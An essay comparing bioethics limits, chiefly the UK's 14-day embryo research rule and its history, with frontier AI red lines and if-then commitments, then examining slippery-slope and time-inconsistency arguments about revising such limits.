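# Red lines that can be revised: what bioethics prohibitions teach about frontier AI thresholds

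## What a red line is and what parts it has

In the regulation of science and technology, a red line is a limit on an activity or capability that someone announces in advance. The limit may apply without exception, or people may be allowed to pass it after meeting stated conditions. The best-known example in biology is the 14-day rule, which bars scientists in the UK and many other countries from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. AI companies have been writing their own limits since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most are promises about what the company will do if it finds that one of its models can, for example, help a beginner make a biological weapon.

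People set limits like these based on what they know at the time, then live under them for decades. If nobody can ever change a limit, it will probably end up forbidding something that most people have come to think is worth doing, and they will abandon it. But a limit doesn't restrain the people it binds if they can change it whenever it gets in their way.

The philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee recommended the 14-day rule in 1984, worried most about limits that give way. Defending the rule in 2017, she wrote that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope, even though scientists had persuaded her that an extra two or three days would teach them a surprising amount. The ethicists John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord, however, wrote in an article reported by BioEdge that the rule "should not become a dogma in itself" and proposed extending it to 28 days.

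A red line has about eight parts, and people can change one without changing the others, so they have more options than keeping a number or dropping it. Understanding the parts requires a little embryology and a few terms from AI.

### Embryos, briefly

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, describes how an embryo develops in *The 14-day rule for embryo research: Studying early human development* (2025). After fertilisation, when egg and sperm join, the cell divides repeatedly to form a compact cluster. The cluster becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball whose outer layer will form much of the placenta and whose inner cells include those that will form the body. In a pregnancy, the blastocyst implants around day six or seven, burrowing into the lining of the womb. Clinics routinely keep embryos alive in a dish for up to a week for IVF. Keeping them alive longer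 is harder because the dish has to provide what the womb normally would.

The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about two weeks. It begins gastrulation, when a single layer of cells becomes three, each of which forms different organs. The streak also matters to ethicists because an embryo loses the ability to split into twins at around this time, so from then on it can become at most one individual.

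Rules on gene editing depend on the distinction between somatic and germline cells. Somatic cells are the ordinary cells of the body, such as skin or liver cells, and a change to their DNA affects only the patient. Germline cells are eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them, and the patient's children can inherit a change made there. An edit to a very early embryo can reach both kinds of cell. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became babies. Those babies could pass the edits on to their own children, unlike a sick adult whose somatic cells are changed by gene therapy.

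### AI models, briefly

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developers cannot tell from its design everything it will be able to do, so they run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a particular thing, usually something dangerous. A safeguard prevents a dangerous capability from causing harm. For example, developers monitor what users ask for and train models to refuse certain requests. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who obtains them may be able to undo the refusal training.

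An if-then commitment combines these parts. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do that may release it only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to extract the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. If the developer can do neither, it should not even keep the model.

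An experiment could settle whether a model has reached X by giving determined people with no training some basic equipment and the model, giving a control group the equipment alone, and counting how many in each group produce a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel, to learn which steps a novice needs the most help with. At the time of the primer, testers most often used a set of chemistry and biology questions, which required far fewer resources but were easier than the real task.

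A model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but doing well does not show that it would. A low score can also be misleading if the testers did not work hard enough to draw out the model's best performance, and a high score can overstate the ability of a model that has memorised similar questions. For these reasons, the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

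### The eight parts

The UK's version of the 14-day rule has all eight parts, and several of them appear in a few lines of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*.

The *reason* is what the limit is for. Warnock's committee concluded that the human embryo deserves some legal protection, but not absolute protection. The Nuffield Council's companion briefing, *The 14-day rule for embryo research: Ethical considerations* (2025), notes that the committee was clear that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status on day 14. The reason therefore did not determine the exact number of days, and Warnock acknowledged that the number might have been slightly different.

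The *proxy* is the scale on which people measure, and the *threshold* is the mark on that scale. The committee cared about how far an embryo had developed, but the law counts days. If the limit had been a stage of development, Warnock explained, a scientist accused of breaking it could have replied that this embryo was unusually slow, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. Counting days avoids this because, in her words, "everyone can count up to 14". The Act also uses a stage of development. No licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 whether or not anyone can see it. The limit therefore comes earlier for an embryo that develops quickly, but never later than the end of day 14.

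AI has no obvious equivalent of the calendar. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes one way to set a threshold without one. Regulators describe one boundary on the side of clearly acceptable behaviour and another on the side of clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The post rates an AI system copying itself without human approval as fairly easy to define this way. "Power-seeking" is much harder, because a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is also, in a sense, seeking power.

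The *scope definition* settles what the limit applies to. The Act covers live human embryos outside the body. Bristows' *Could research on 16-19 day human embryo provide insight into ban* explains that scientists in England could lawfully study an embryo 16 to 19 days old because it was not alive, so a different statute governed it. The scope definition also sets when the 14-day count starts. In 1990, it started on the day "the gametes are mixed". Parliament later changed this to the day the process of creating the embryo began, but kept the 14-day limit. The new wording covers embryos made by cloning, for which the count would never have started under the old wording because no sperm meets an egg.

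The *instrument* is the form the limit takes, and it determines who has to obey. A statute binds everyone in the country. A funding rule binds only those who want the money. Professional guidelines work through the institutions and journals that choose to follow them, as many follow those of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). A company policy binds the company that wrote it, which can usually rewrite it.

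The *detector* is whoever or whatever finds out that someone has reached the threshold. For British embryo research, it is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses laboratories and inspects their records. For AI, it is mostly capability evaluations, such as those designed by the nonprofit METR. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director, Chris Painter, describes a common view that these evaluations are for setting the thresholds at which a company must tighten its information security.

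The *consequence* is what must then happen. Culturing a human embryo past the limit can bring up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. Under an if-then commitment, by contrast, a developer whose model reaches the threshold has done nothing wrong. It has acquired duties, and would be at fault if it carried on without meeting them.

The *revision rule* sets out who may change the limit, on what grounds and by what steps. The amended Act makes its limits easier to tighten than to relax. A minister can make regulations that widen the definition of an embryo "in the light of developments in science or medicine", and other regulations can forbid further uses of embryos. Regulations can also relax the ban on placing altered eggs or embryos in a woman, but only for techniques meant to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, an inherited disorder of the cell's energy supply. The Act gives ministers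 no comparable power to extend the 14-day limit, so extending it takes a new Act of Parliament.

Karnofsky's weapons example looks incomplete by comparison. Its reason and consequence are clear, but its threshold depends on phrases such as "substantial chance" and "catastrophically damaging", which someone still has to make testable. It also omits who may change the commitment and on what grounds. These gaps are forgivable in a teaching example, but a real policy has to fill them. A later Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper observed that most attempts to specify such capabilities had so far come from the AI companies themselves. A company that also runs the tests sets the limit, checks whether it has been crossed and decides what happens next.

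### Kept, replaced or ignored

A limit has collapsed when it no longer changes anyone's conduct, even if its text survives. The test is how people behave when they are able to cross the line and would gain by it. The limit is working if they hold back, and it has collapsed if they cross openly and nobody imposes the consequence. A single breach that the authorities punish is not a collapse.

This test cannot be applied to a limit that nobody can reach yet. According to Warnock, no one had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days until 2016, so the first quarter-century of compliance with the 14-day rule is weak evidence that it restrained anyone. She recognized this problem and expected opponents of embryo research to say that the rule had survived only because no researcher could reach the limit. Better evidence came in 2016, when researchers gave up something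 they wanted by destroying an embryo at 13 days to comply with the law.

Collapse is one of four things that can happen to a limit, and the debate over the 14-day rule has touched on all of them.

- **Kept.** The rule is still the law in the UK as of December 2026.
- **Replaced by another limit.** The HFEA has recommended that the government extend the time limit, and according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, the figure it had in mind was 28 days.
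- **Replaced by case-by-case review.** Here a committee judges each project and no general maximum applies. The ISSCR moved towards this in its 2021 guidelines. The law professor Henry Greely, in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022), called the absence of any time limit an important mistake, "albeit one made for understandable reasons".
- **Ignored.** This is collapse. Opponents of the 1990 Act predicted it, arguing that scientists would soon disregard the limit and that it would become a dead letter.

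A proposal can combine a fixed limit with case-by-case review below it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) concluded in December that there is a strong case for a new legal maximum of 30 days. Under its plan, any project going past day 14 would also have to justify its own time limit, which the HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce as a condition of the licence.

Embryos could be grown to day 20 because Parliament had replaced the 14-day rule or because scientists had stopped obeying it. The difference would show later, in whether people stopped at the new limit. Those who fear a slippery slope doubt that they would. The Council's ethics briefing also reports the view that the rule is like a fence, where society pauses, looks at what has changed and decides whether to go on.

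### Moral status and risk

Some limits exist because people think something deserves respect, such as an embryo or a person's dignity. Others exist because crossing them would probably get someone hurt. The reason for a limit determines how a new finding can affect it.

Karnofsky's weapons example is purely about risk. If testers show that the model cannot help a novice after all, or that its safeguards hold against determined attackers, there is no longer a case for holding the model back. The safeguards that will let work continue can therefore be named years ahead in an if-then commitment. No safeguard can answer an objection to destroying an embryo on day 15, because that objection does not depend on how well the laboratory is run.

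How much evidence matters in the embryo case depends on what a person thinks gives an embryo moral status. The Council's ethics briefing sets out the range of views. Findings about day 14 or day 28 don't matter to people who believe that an embryo has full moral status from conception, and they would not have accepted a 14-day limit either. People who tie moral status to a physical trait, such as the capacity for pain, have to consider how the nervous system develops. Appleby and Bredenoord appealed to this view when they argued, in BioEdge's summary, that a 28-day embryo has no proximate capacity to feel pain. For gradualists, who think that moral status grows as the embryo develops, the likely benefits of research matter a good deal, because fewer miscarriages might justify another week of culture.

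The 14-day rule is also a compromise between people who hold these different views, so public opinion is relevant. The same briefing cites a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in the UK, in which 48% favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it where it was, 10% wanted to ban embryo research altogether and 23% did not know. A poll can't establish whether a model can help make a nerve agent, though it might reasonably inform how much of that risk a country will accept. Warnock thought that scientific evidence alone could never bring about a change to the embryo limit, because suspicion of scientists ran too deep, "perhaps especially in Parliament". She feared that changing the limit would take something as elaborate as her own committee, with its many non-scientists.

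AI red lines can rest on danger or on rights. *Extreme risks AI parliamentary role in setting limits*, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, lists four areas of extreme risk: offensive hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Evidence about danger bears directly on red lines in these areas. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) instead argues for red lines on the grounds of human rights, dignity and agency. If a ban on mass surveillance rests on people's liberty, proof that the cameras have become more accurate is no reason to lift it, and may strengthen the case for keeping it.

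Many limits rest on both grounds. People oppose heritable genome editing, which alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, because it might injure the child. Some of them also think no one should choose the genes of later generations, however safe the method. A trial showing that the method is safe would address only the first objection.

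## How the 14-day limit on embryo research was chosen

The 14-day limit entered public policy through a US decision about research funding. In the 1970s, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised in a dish, without first getting advice from an Ethics Advisory Board. Vanderbilt University applied for funding in 1977, and the Board agreed in May 1978 to review the application. Two months later, Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England, and the department's secretary asked the Board to consider the whole subject.

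The Ethics Advisory Board issued *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) after eleven public hearings. Its members agreed that the human embryo deserves "profound respect", though not necessarily the full rights of a person. They called IVF research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", by which they meant defensible but still open to legitimate dispute. Their conditions included that the research aim mainly at making IVF safe and effective, that egg and sperm donors consent to it, and that scientists stop growing an embryo at "the stage normally associated with the completion of implantation (14 days after fertilization)". This first version of the limit was defined by a stage of development, with the day given only in brackets.

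### How Warnock's committee reached the same number

The British government appointed Mary Warnock's sixteen-member committee in July 1982 to consider issues ranging from sperm donation to surrogacy. Its conclusions are in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report. The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It declined to say when life or personhood begins, because it thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements.

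Members conceded that they could find "no one single identifiable stage" after which scientists should not keep an embryo alive, because development is continuous and each stage depends on the one before. They decided that they needed a precise limit anyway, "in order to allay public anxiety".

Sarah Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019) draws on committee files that she had found in a government repository three years earlier. The files include a tally of letters prepared for the committee's meeting of 9 November 1983, which dealt only with embryo research. Eight letters supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, wrote in an internal memo that Warnock personally had no objection to experiments at any stage, but Croft thought Warnock recognised that public feeling required controls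 and probably a cut-off.

The people and organisations who advised the committee proposed stopping points from fertilisation to the fourth week. The dates below are the committee's own, except for the suggestion of 20 days, which Franklin found in a letter to the Home Office.

| Days after fertilisation | What happens | Who wanted to stop there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Egg and sperm unite | Opponents of all embryo research, including three committee members |
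| 6 | Implantation begins | Some groups that gave evidence |
| 11–13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14–15 | The primitive streak appears; last point at which identical twins can form | British Medical Association (day 14) |
| 17 | The neural groove, the first sign of a nervous system, appears | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 20 | No particular event | The Home Office's chief inspector |
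| 22–23 | The neural tube begins to close | People for whom only pain mattered, some of whom would subtract a few days |

In December 1983, the committee settled on a limit of 14 days. According to the minutes that Franklin quotes, some members argued that scientists already widely regarded this limit as reasonable. By day 14, an embryo in the womb would have finished implanting and the primitive streak would have just begun to form, so members could accept the limit without agreeing on which of the two events mattered.

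Even so, seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed all of it. The other four accepted experiments on embryos left over from fertility treatment but objected to creating embryos for research. The limit did not settle this second disagreement, which was about where embryos came from rather than their age.

The committee could also have been more open about its reasoning. It received 695 letters and submissions from the public, and evidence from around 300 experts and organisations. But *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the committee never published this evidence or explained how it influenced the recommendations.

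### Testing the reasons

As Croft remembered it, an argument about individuality persuaded most members. Until the primitive streak forms, nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one individual, two or none. If no particular individual exists yet, the argument goes, an experiment cannot wrong one.

A critic writing in Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* found the twinning argument an odd basis for the rule, since an embryo used in research will never become an individual anyway. A more basic problem is that something that can divide into two may still be one thing before it divides. An opponent of embryo research could also reply that an embryo that could become two people deserves at least as much protection as one that could become only one person. The twinning argument gives people a reason to treat early embryos differently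 only if they already think moral status requires a settled individual.

Embryologists can see the primitive streak, and it marks the point at which the future body begins to take shape. According to papers prepared for the November meeting, most cells of the very early embryo form the placenta and membranes, and only a few become "the embryo proper". That makes the streak a sensible landmark, but the committee had already accepted that no part of the developmental process is more important than another, so someone could have preferred a different landmark without being wrong about the biology.

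On the committee's dates, the neural groove appears at day 17 and working nerves come considerably later. Many people nonetheless believe that the limit exists because a nervous system appears at day 14, a mistake that the critic in Progress Educational Trust had often met and corrected. It survives in academic writing. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes the streak as the point at which the embryo sets up the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord. The absence of a nervous system is a good reason to think that an embryo feels nothing at day 14, but it is an equally good reason at day 16.

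Critics who thought 14 days was too early argued that if only suffering counts against an experiment, scientists could have worked until nearly the end of the third week, even with a few days subtracted for safety. In their view, stopping at day 14 gave up knowledge without sparing any embryo pain. The committee did not dispute the embryology, but it held that the human embryo has a special status whether or not it can feel, so an argument from pain alone could not set the limit.

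Implantation is the weakest of the reasons for choosing day 14 exactly. The Ethics Advisory Board reported that implantation ends at day 14, but Warnock's committee put the end at days 11 to 13. An embryo in a dish also has no womb to implant in, so the date only marks when an embryo in a womb would finish implanting.

*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* argues that 14 days was not an arbitrary choice, because both reports gave specific reasons for it. Those reasons do support stopping around the end of the second week, particularly for people who care about individuality, but none of them shows that day 14 is better than day 13.

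### The objection to any day at all

Many people who wrote to the committee held that, from fertilisation, an embryo has the same moral status as a child. On this view, choosing any day as the limit is a mistake, because nobody may do harmful research on a child and an embryo cannot consent to research of any kind. Supporters accepted that a ban would slow work on infertility and inherited disease, but thought the principle more important.

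In their dissent to the Warnock Report, the three members who opposed all embryo research, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, argued that it was wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They did not go as far as claiming that an embryo is already a person. They argued that an embryo has this potential because it will develop into a person in the right environment, while an egg or a sperm alone will not, even in the best surroundings.

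Defenders of research often answered that many embryos die naturally. The Ethics Advisory Board cited an estimate that only 37% of fertilised eggs survive to birth, and used the high rate of loss to argue that some loss was acceptable in helping infertile couples. This argument is weak, because the deaths of many infants from disease in past centuries did not give anyone permission to kill one. A better answer, though also a moral claim, is that having the potential to gain a status is different from already having it.

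The dissenters also predicted that scientists would press for more time. Six years before the limit became law, they wrote that "already voices are being raised" for research past day 14.

### Why Warnock wanted a number

Warnock thought the limit had to be set in days, even if no exact day is uniquely right. She thought that naming a developmental stage and leaving experts to recognise it would not work. Besides the problem of the slow-developing embryo, she worried that a scientist would propose another developmental point as more important. In an interview quoted in *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* (Franklin, 2020), she said that a developmental point "would be disputable", whereas days could be marked off one by one.

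Her argument separates the reasons for having a line from the reasons for where it is placed. The primitive streak and twinning gave the committee a justification for stopping at about that time, and counting in days gave it a limit that people could apply without reopening the justification. A laboratory's records show when egg and sperm were brought together and when the embryo was destroyed, so an inspector who knows no embryology can check the limit by subtracting one date from the other.

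Croft said in a 2008 interview that the committee did not want to base the 14-day limit on scientists' inability to keep embryos alive any longer, because "some clever person" would eventually manage 21 days and leave the committee without a justifiable position. A paper prepared for the committee had given the same warning about limits based on what was technically possible. Croft called the justification the committee did use "a bit tortuous" and did not think it would hold up intellectually in the long run.

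This admission weakens Warnock's case less than it seems to. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a convention, and drivers can obey it without believing that driving at 31 is wrong. But people who accept a number because it is convenient have no strong reason to defend it against another that is equally easy to count.

### Powell's bill

The compromise nearly failed within a year. The MP Enoch Powell introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have let doctors create or possess an IVF embryo only to help a named woman have a child. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), the official record of the 15 February debate, begins with MPs presenting the last of a set of petitions against embryo research that had gathered 2 million signatures.

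Powell asked the House to assume that his ban would prevent the discovery of useful medical knowledge, and to decide that the ban was worth that loss. He refused to say when a human being begins. He based his case on human dignity and on a revulsion that he believed most of the country shared. He was also indignant that Parliament might hand its judgement to a body that would decide "from case to case" whether experiments could go ahead.

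Powell's opponents needed a way to defend research to people who found it distasteful. Jo Richardson, a Labour MP, drew on the views of the National Federation of Women's Institutes, which had consulted its county branches. Almost all the branches found the idea of research on embryos repellent, but they "reluctantly" agreed with Warnock's committee that scientists should be able to do it under licence, up to the fourteenth day. Richardson urged the government to set up a licensing authority, so that MPs could vote against Powell's bill without voting for uncontrolled experiments.

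Norman St John-Stevas, who supported the bill, replied that the committee had given no logical basis for the 14-day limit and that "there would be endless pressure for its relaxation". MPs approved the bill's general principle at second reading by 238 votes to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a law based on Warnock's compromise.

The bill then ran out of time. A bill from an individual MP usually needs the government's help to get through all its stages, and ministers disagreed about this one. Most of the Cabinet had abstained, according to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985). Hansard's *Unborn Children (Protection) Bill* (1985) records a minister telling Powell that his bill would stop research on safe ways to test embryos for genetic disorders before placing them in the womb. Scientists and clinicians also lobbied against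 the bill, and Progress Educational Trust, the charity that grew out of their campaign, credits them with stopping it. A supporter of the ban, quoted in a later debate in Hansard, complained that a minority had used tactics to thwart the will of Parliament.

Parliamentary procedure therefore defeated the bill, with some help from the 14-day limit. The limit gave MPs who wanted neither a ban nor unrestricted research a definite proposal to support, and the delay gave its advocates time to win people over. Franklin recounts that Warnock and Anne McLaren, the committee's leading biologist, spent much of the next five years lobbying for it. Opponents kept lobbying too. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1990) records an MP complaining on 23 April 1990, while the government's own bill was before the Commons, that every member had just been sent a plastic model of a foetus. Parliament passed the Act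 that November.

### What each side got

The Act, often remembered as a prohibition, also legalised research that a large majority of voting MPs had been ready to ban in 1985. Scientists could experiment on human embryos for up to two weeks, and could even create embryos for the purpose. In return, they accepted licences, inspections and the threat of prison. The public got a promise that research would stop at a definite point, which only a vote in Parliament could move.

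The 14-day limit restricted scientists very little when the Ethics Advisory Board proposed it. Keeping an embryo alive in a dish was still a challenge, and 14 days "seemed like more than enough time", according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*. The limit had a lot of headroom, the time between setting a limit and science being able to reach it. Even in 2004, American researchers mostly used embryos five or six days old. That year, Alison McCook reported in *Panel limits use of embryos* that the President's Council on Bioethics had proposed a US limit of 10 to 14 days. A Council staff member told her that the recommendations "don't limit research as it's practiced now".

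The 14-day limit was easy to agree on because scientists did not have to give up any experiment they were able to do. Opponents of embryo research gained the least, since the limit allowed the experiments they objected to and prohibited only those that nobody could yet perform.

### What the Act says, and who enforces it

The committee had recommended a fixed limit of 14 days after fertilisation. In the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, Parliament set the limit at day 14 or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first.

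The Act is also slightly stricter than the committee's proposal because its 14 days include the day of mixing. If a scientist mixes egg and sperm on 1 March, the time runs out at the end of 14 March, one day earlier than under the committee's proposal. Time the embryo spends frozen does not count under either version.

Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, and the HFEA cannot license work past the 14-day limit. This partly answers Powell's complaint about handing moral judgements to a committee, because Parliament set the limit and the HFEA decides case by case what scientists may do within it.

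The Warnock Report set out how such licensing should work. Each licence would cover one project, expire when the project ended, and name a person responsible. Applicants would have to explain why they could not reach their goal without human embryos, roughly how many they needed, where the embryos would come from, how many days they would keep them, and how they would dispose of them. Inspectors would visit the premises and check the records. The committee wanted a lay person to chair the licensing body, so that scientists would not be supervising themselves. It called creating the body by far its most urgent recommendation and wrote that none of the others could have any practical impact until the body existed.

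So a British scientist who wanted to grow an embryo past day 14 would have to deceive the inspectors, and would risk prosecution as well as losing the licence. Without inspectors, enforcement would have depended on someone in the laboratory reporting a colleague.

### Other countries

The United States proposed the 14-day limit before Britain did, but did not enact a federal criminal law like Britain's to enforce it. The Ethics Advisory Board could only advise on ethics and funding. It hoped its conditions would also guide the review boards of universities and hospitals, which had to review research on human subjects even when it was not federally funded. Private clinics that took no federal money were outside this system.

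Control over funding can still strongly affect research. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported in 1979 that the government had given no new grants for IVF research since August 1975, and that experiments had virtually ceased without them. But the Board expected private clinics to start offering IVF soon, and gave this as a reason for the government to get involved. A government that withholds money also loses the chance to attach conditions to it. An official panel on embryo research supported the 14-day limit again in 1994.

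Other countries put the limit into law or into guidelines without criminal penalties. A 2025 Spanish-language review of *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, a book by Franklin and the lawyer Emily Jackson, lists the UK, Spain and Denmark among the countries with a statutory limit, and adds that many scientific societies have adopted it voluntarily. Franklin counted more than a dozen countries that restrict research to the first 14 days, including India and China. Germany's law rests instead on an absolute ethical principle. Franklin contrasts this with the British settlement, which Parliament has been able to revise while keeping public support.

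According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country whose regulations expressly permit embryo research uses some version of the limit. This excludes countries that ban the research or have no rules on it. The limit spread this widely even though the number was first written in brackets. Countries gave up little by adopting a limit that no laboratory could yet reach. When an American and a British team came close in 2016, both stopped, although only the British team was legally required to.

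## Why moving a line once can make it easier to move again

Warnock's case for never moving the 14-day limit depends on the claim that a first extension would make a second more likely. Lawyers and economists have worked out several ways this can happen, mostly by studying gun control, inflation and trade. Some have also found reasons to think that an inflexible rule will break down sooner than a flexible one.

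### Limits that hold because everyone expects them to

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose the booth because they expected the other person to choose it by the same reasoning, even though it is not an especially good place to meet. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

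Enemies can also use focal points. Two armies that both want to contain a war may stop at a river, or refrain from using poison gas, without signing anything. "No gas" works as a limit because both sides know what it means, whereas each would have its own idea of "only a little gas" and could not rely on the other to stop at the same amount. Once one side breaks a conspicuous limit, the next one that both would recognise may be much less restrictive.

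The 14-day limit has some of the same advantages, because it is exactly two weeks and already in wide use. Anyone who proposes 17 days has to explain why not 18. Moving a limit like this weakens people's expectation that it will stay where it is, and that expectation is what kept them to it.

People may still settle on a new line after the old one moves. In September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and drivers did not start treating the side of the road as negotiable. They all switched at once, on a date the government had announced, to a rule that was just as easy to recognise.

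### How one decision can bring on the next

The law professor Eugene Volokh gives the fullest account of the other mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later make decision B, which you oppose. This can happen even when B does not resemble A and everyone understands the difference between them.

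Sometimes the first decision makes the second one cheaper. Volokh imagines a town deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Among voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% will vote no at first because of the expense.

| Voters' first choice | Share of voters | Vote for plain cameras | Vote for full surveillance at the outset | Vote for full surveillance once cameras are up |
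|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Full surveillance | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

Full surveillance would lose a vote if it were proposed first, but it wins once the town has paid for the cameras, even though no voter has changed their mind about privacy. The people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least. Extending embryo research could work similarly, because a laboratory that had learned to grow embryos for 28 days would have done much of the work needed to reach day 35.

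A slippery slope can also lead to stricter rules. In another of Volokh's examples, changing the law takes 55% of the vote. A harshly enforced marijuana ban would get only 50%, but a mild ban passes with 60%. Some voters who never wanted a ban dislike seeing people flout the law even more than they dislike the ban, so they now back harsh enforcement, which passes with 60%.

The first decision can change attitudes, because people treat the law as evidence of what is right. In 1979, the US Supreme Court ruled that the police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of internet use in 2001, the two sides argued about whether it was like recording phone numbers, and hardly anyone asked whether the court had been right. Volokh conjectures that the law changes attitudes most where a subject is complicated, people trust the institution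 that made the rule, and many of them have no strong views. Embryo research is complicated, but many people do have strong views about it.

People may also fail to notice a series of small changes. Volokh gives the example of a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which are rare. Most voters would not much care, so a committed minority could get its way, and journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh such step. A limit raised one day at a time would be more likely to escape notice than one raised from 14 days to 28 after a public argument.

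Finally, a decision can change who has power. If a government legalised marijuana but banned advertising it, the new industry could use its money and employees to fight the advertising ban. Power can shift even if nobody lobbies. Suppose half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. If a costly training requirement gradually reduces gun owners to 40% of voters, opposition falls to 47%, although neither group's opinions have changed. Even the appearance of power can sway politicians. After the US House of Representatives passed a gun control bill in 1991, supporters expected more victories because the gun lobby no longer looked unbeatable.

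None of this makes a slide inevitable. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want full surveillance, and those at each extreme prefer plain cameras to the opposite extreme, the moderates can vote with one side to install cameras and with the other to block full surveillance. Volokh's voting figures are invented, and he wrote that his analysis "cries out for empirical research". His examples show what to look for in a particular case, but they can't establish how often slippery slopes occur.

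Fear of a slippery slope may lead people to reject a change they think is good. Volokh suggests making the later step harder when taking the first. For instance, a constitutional right to own guns could make gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would have less reason to fear confiscation. He also suggests deals in which each side gains something, so that neither looks like the winner, and agreeing on how to evaluate a change before adopting it.

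### Promises that look wrong when they fall due

A rule can be hard to keep even without a slippery slope. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a policy can be the best one available when a government announces it, yet look like a mistake when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

One of their examples is building houses on a flood plain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building there is worth 30 to the households. A flood will do 100 of damage to unprotected houses, and a levee that protects them costs taxpayers 50. Households decide whether to build in the first period, and the government decides whether to put up the levee in the second.

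If no households build, the net gain is 0. If they build and the government protects them, society gains 30 from the houses and spends 50 on a levee, a net loss of 20. If they build and the government refuses to protect them, the houses suffer 100 of damage and the net loss is 70. The best plan at the outset is therefore to promise never to build a levee, so that households stay away. But once the houses are there, the government will build one, because spending 50 prevents 100 of damage. Households can foresee this, so they ignore the promise and build. Taxpayers then pay for the levee, and society has a net loss of 20 instead of 0.

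When the government in this example chooses in the second period, it correctly weighs everything its choice can still affect. But it leaves out how people's expectation of that choice affected what they did in the first period. Kydland and Prescott's algebra shows that this omission is harmless only if expectations don't affect those earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the outcome.

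Limits on research can have the same problem. It is easy to forbid an experiment that nobody can do yet. By the time someone can, the benefits are easier to see, and the people who developed the technique may have done so because they expected the limit to be relaxed. Likewise, an AI company that expects to waive its own limit has less reason to pay for the required safeguards early. Each waiver then gives everyone more reason to doubt the next promise.

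Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that people can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also wanted changes to be slow in all but emergencies, and suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after a two-year delay. The delay would let a government change its policy, but not in response to immediate pressure.

Their argument applies when the government knew from the start what it would want to do later. If people learn something they could not have known when they made the rule, changing it may simply correct an error. Outsiders often can't tell these cases apart, because someone breaking an inconvenient promise will usually say that circumstances have changed.

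### Exits that cost something

Trade agreements have the same difficulty. A government that promises low tariffs does not know which of its industries will be in trouble in ten years, or how hard they will lobby. Most agreements therefore include an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a commitment without leaving the agreement or violating it.

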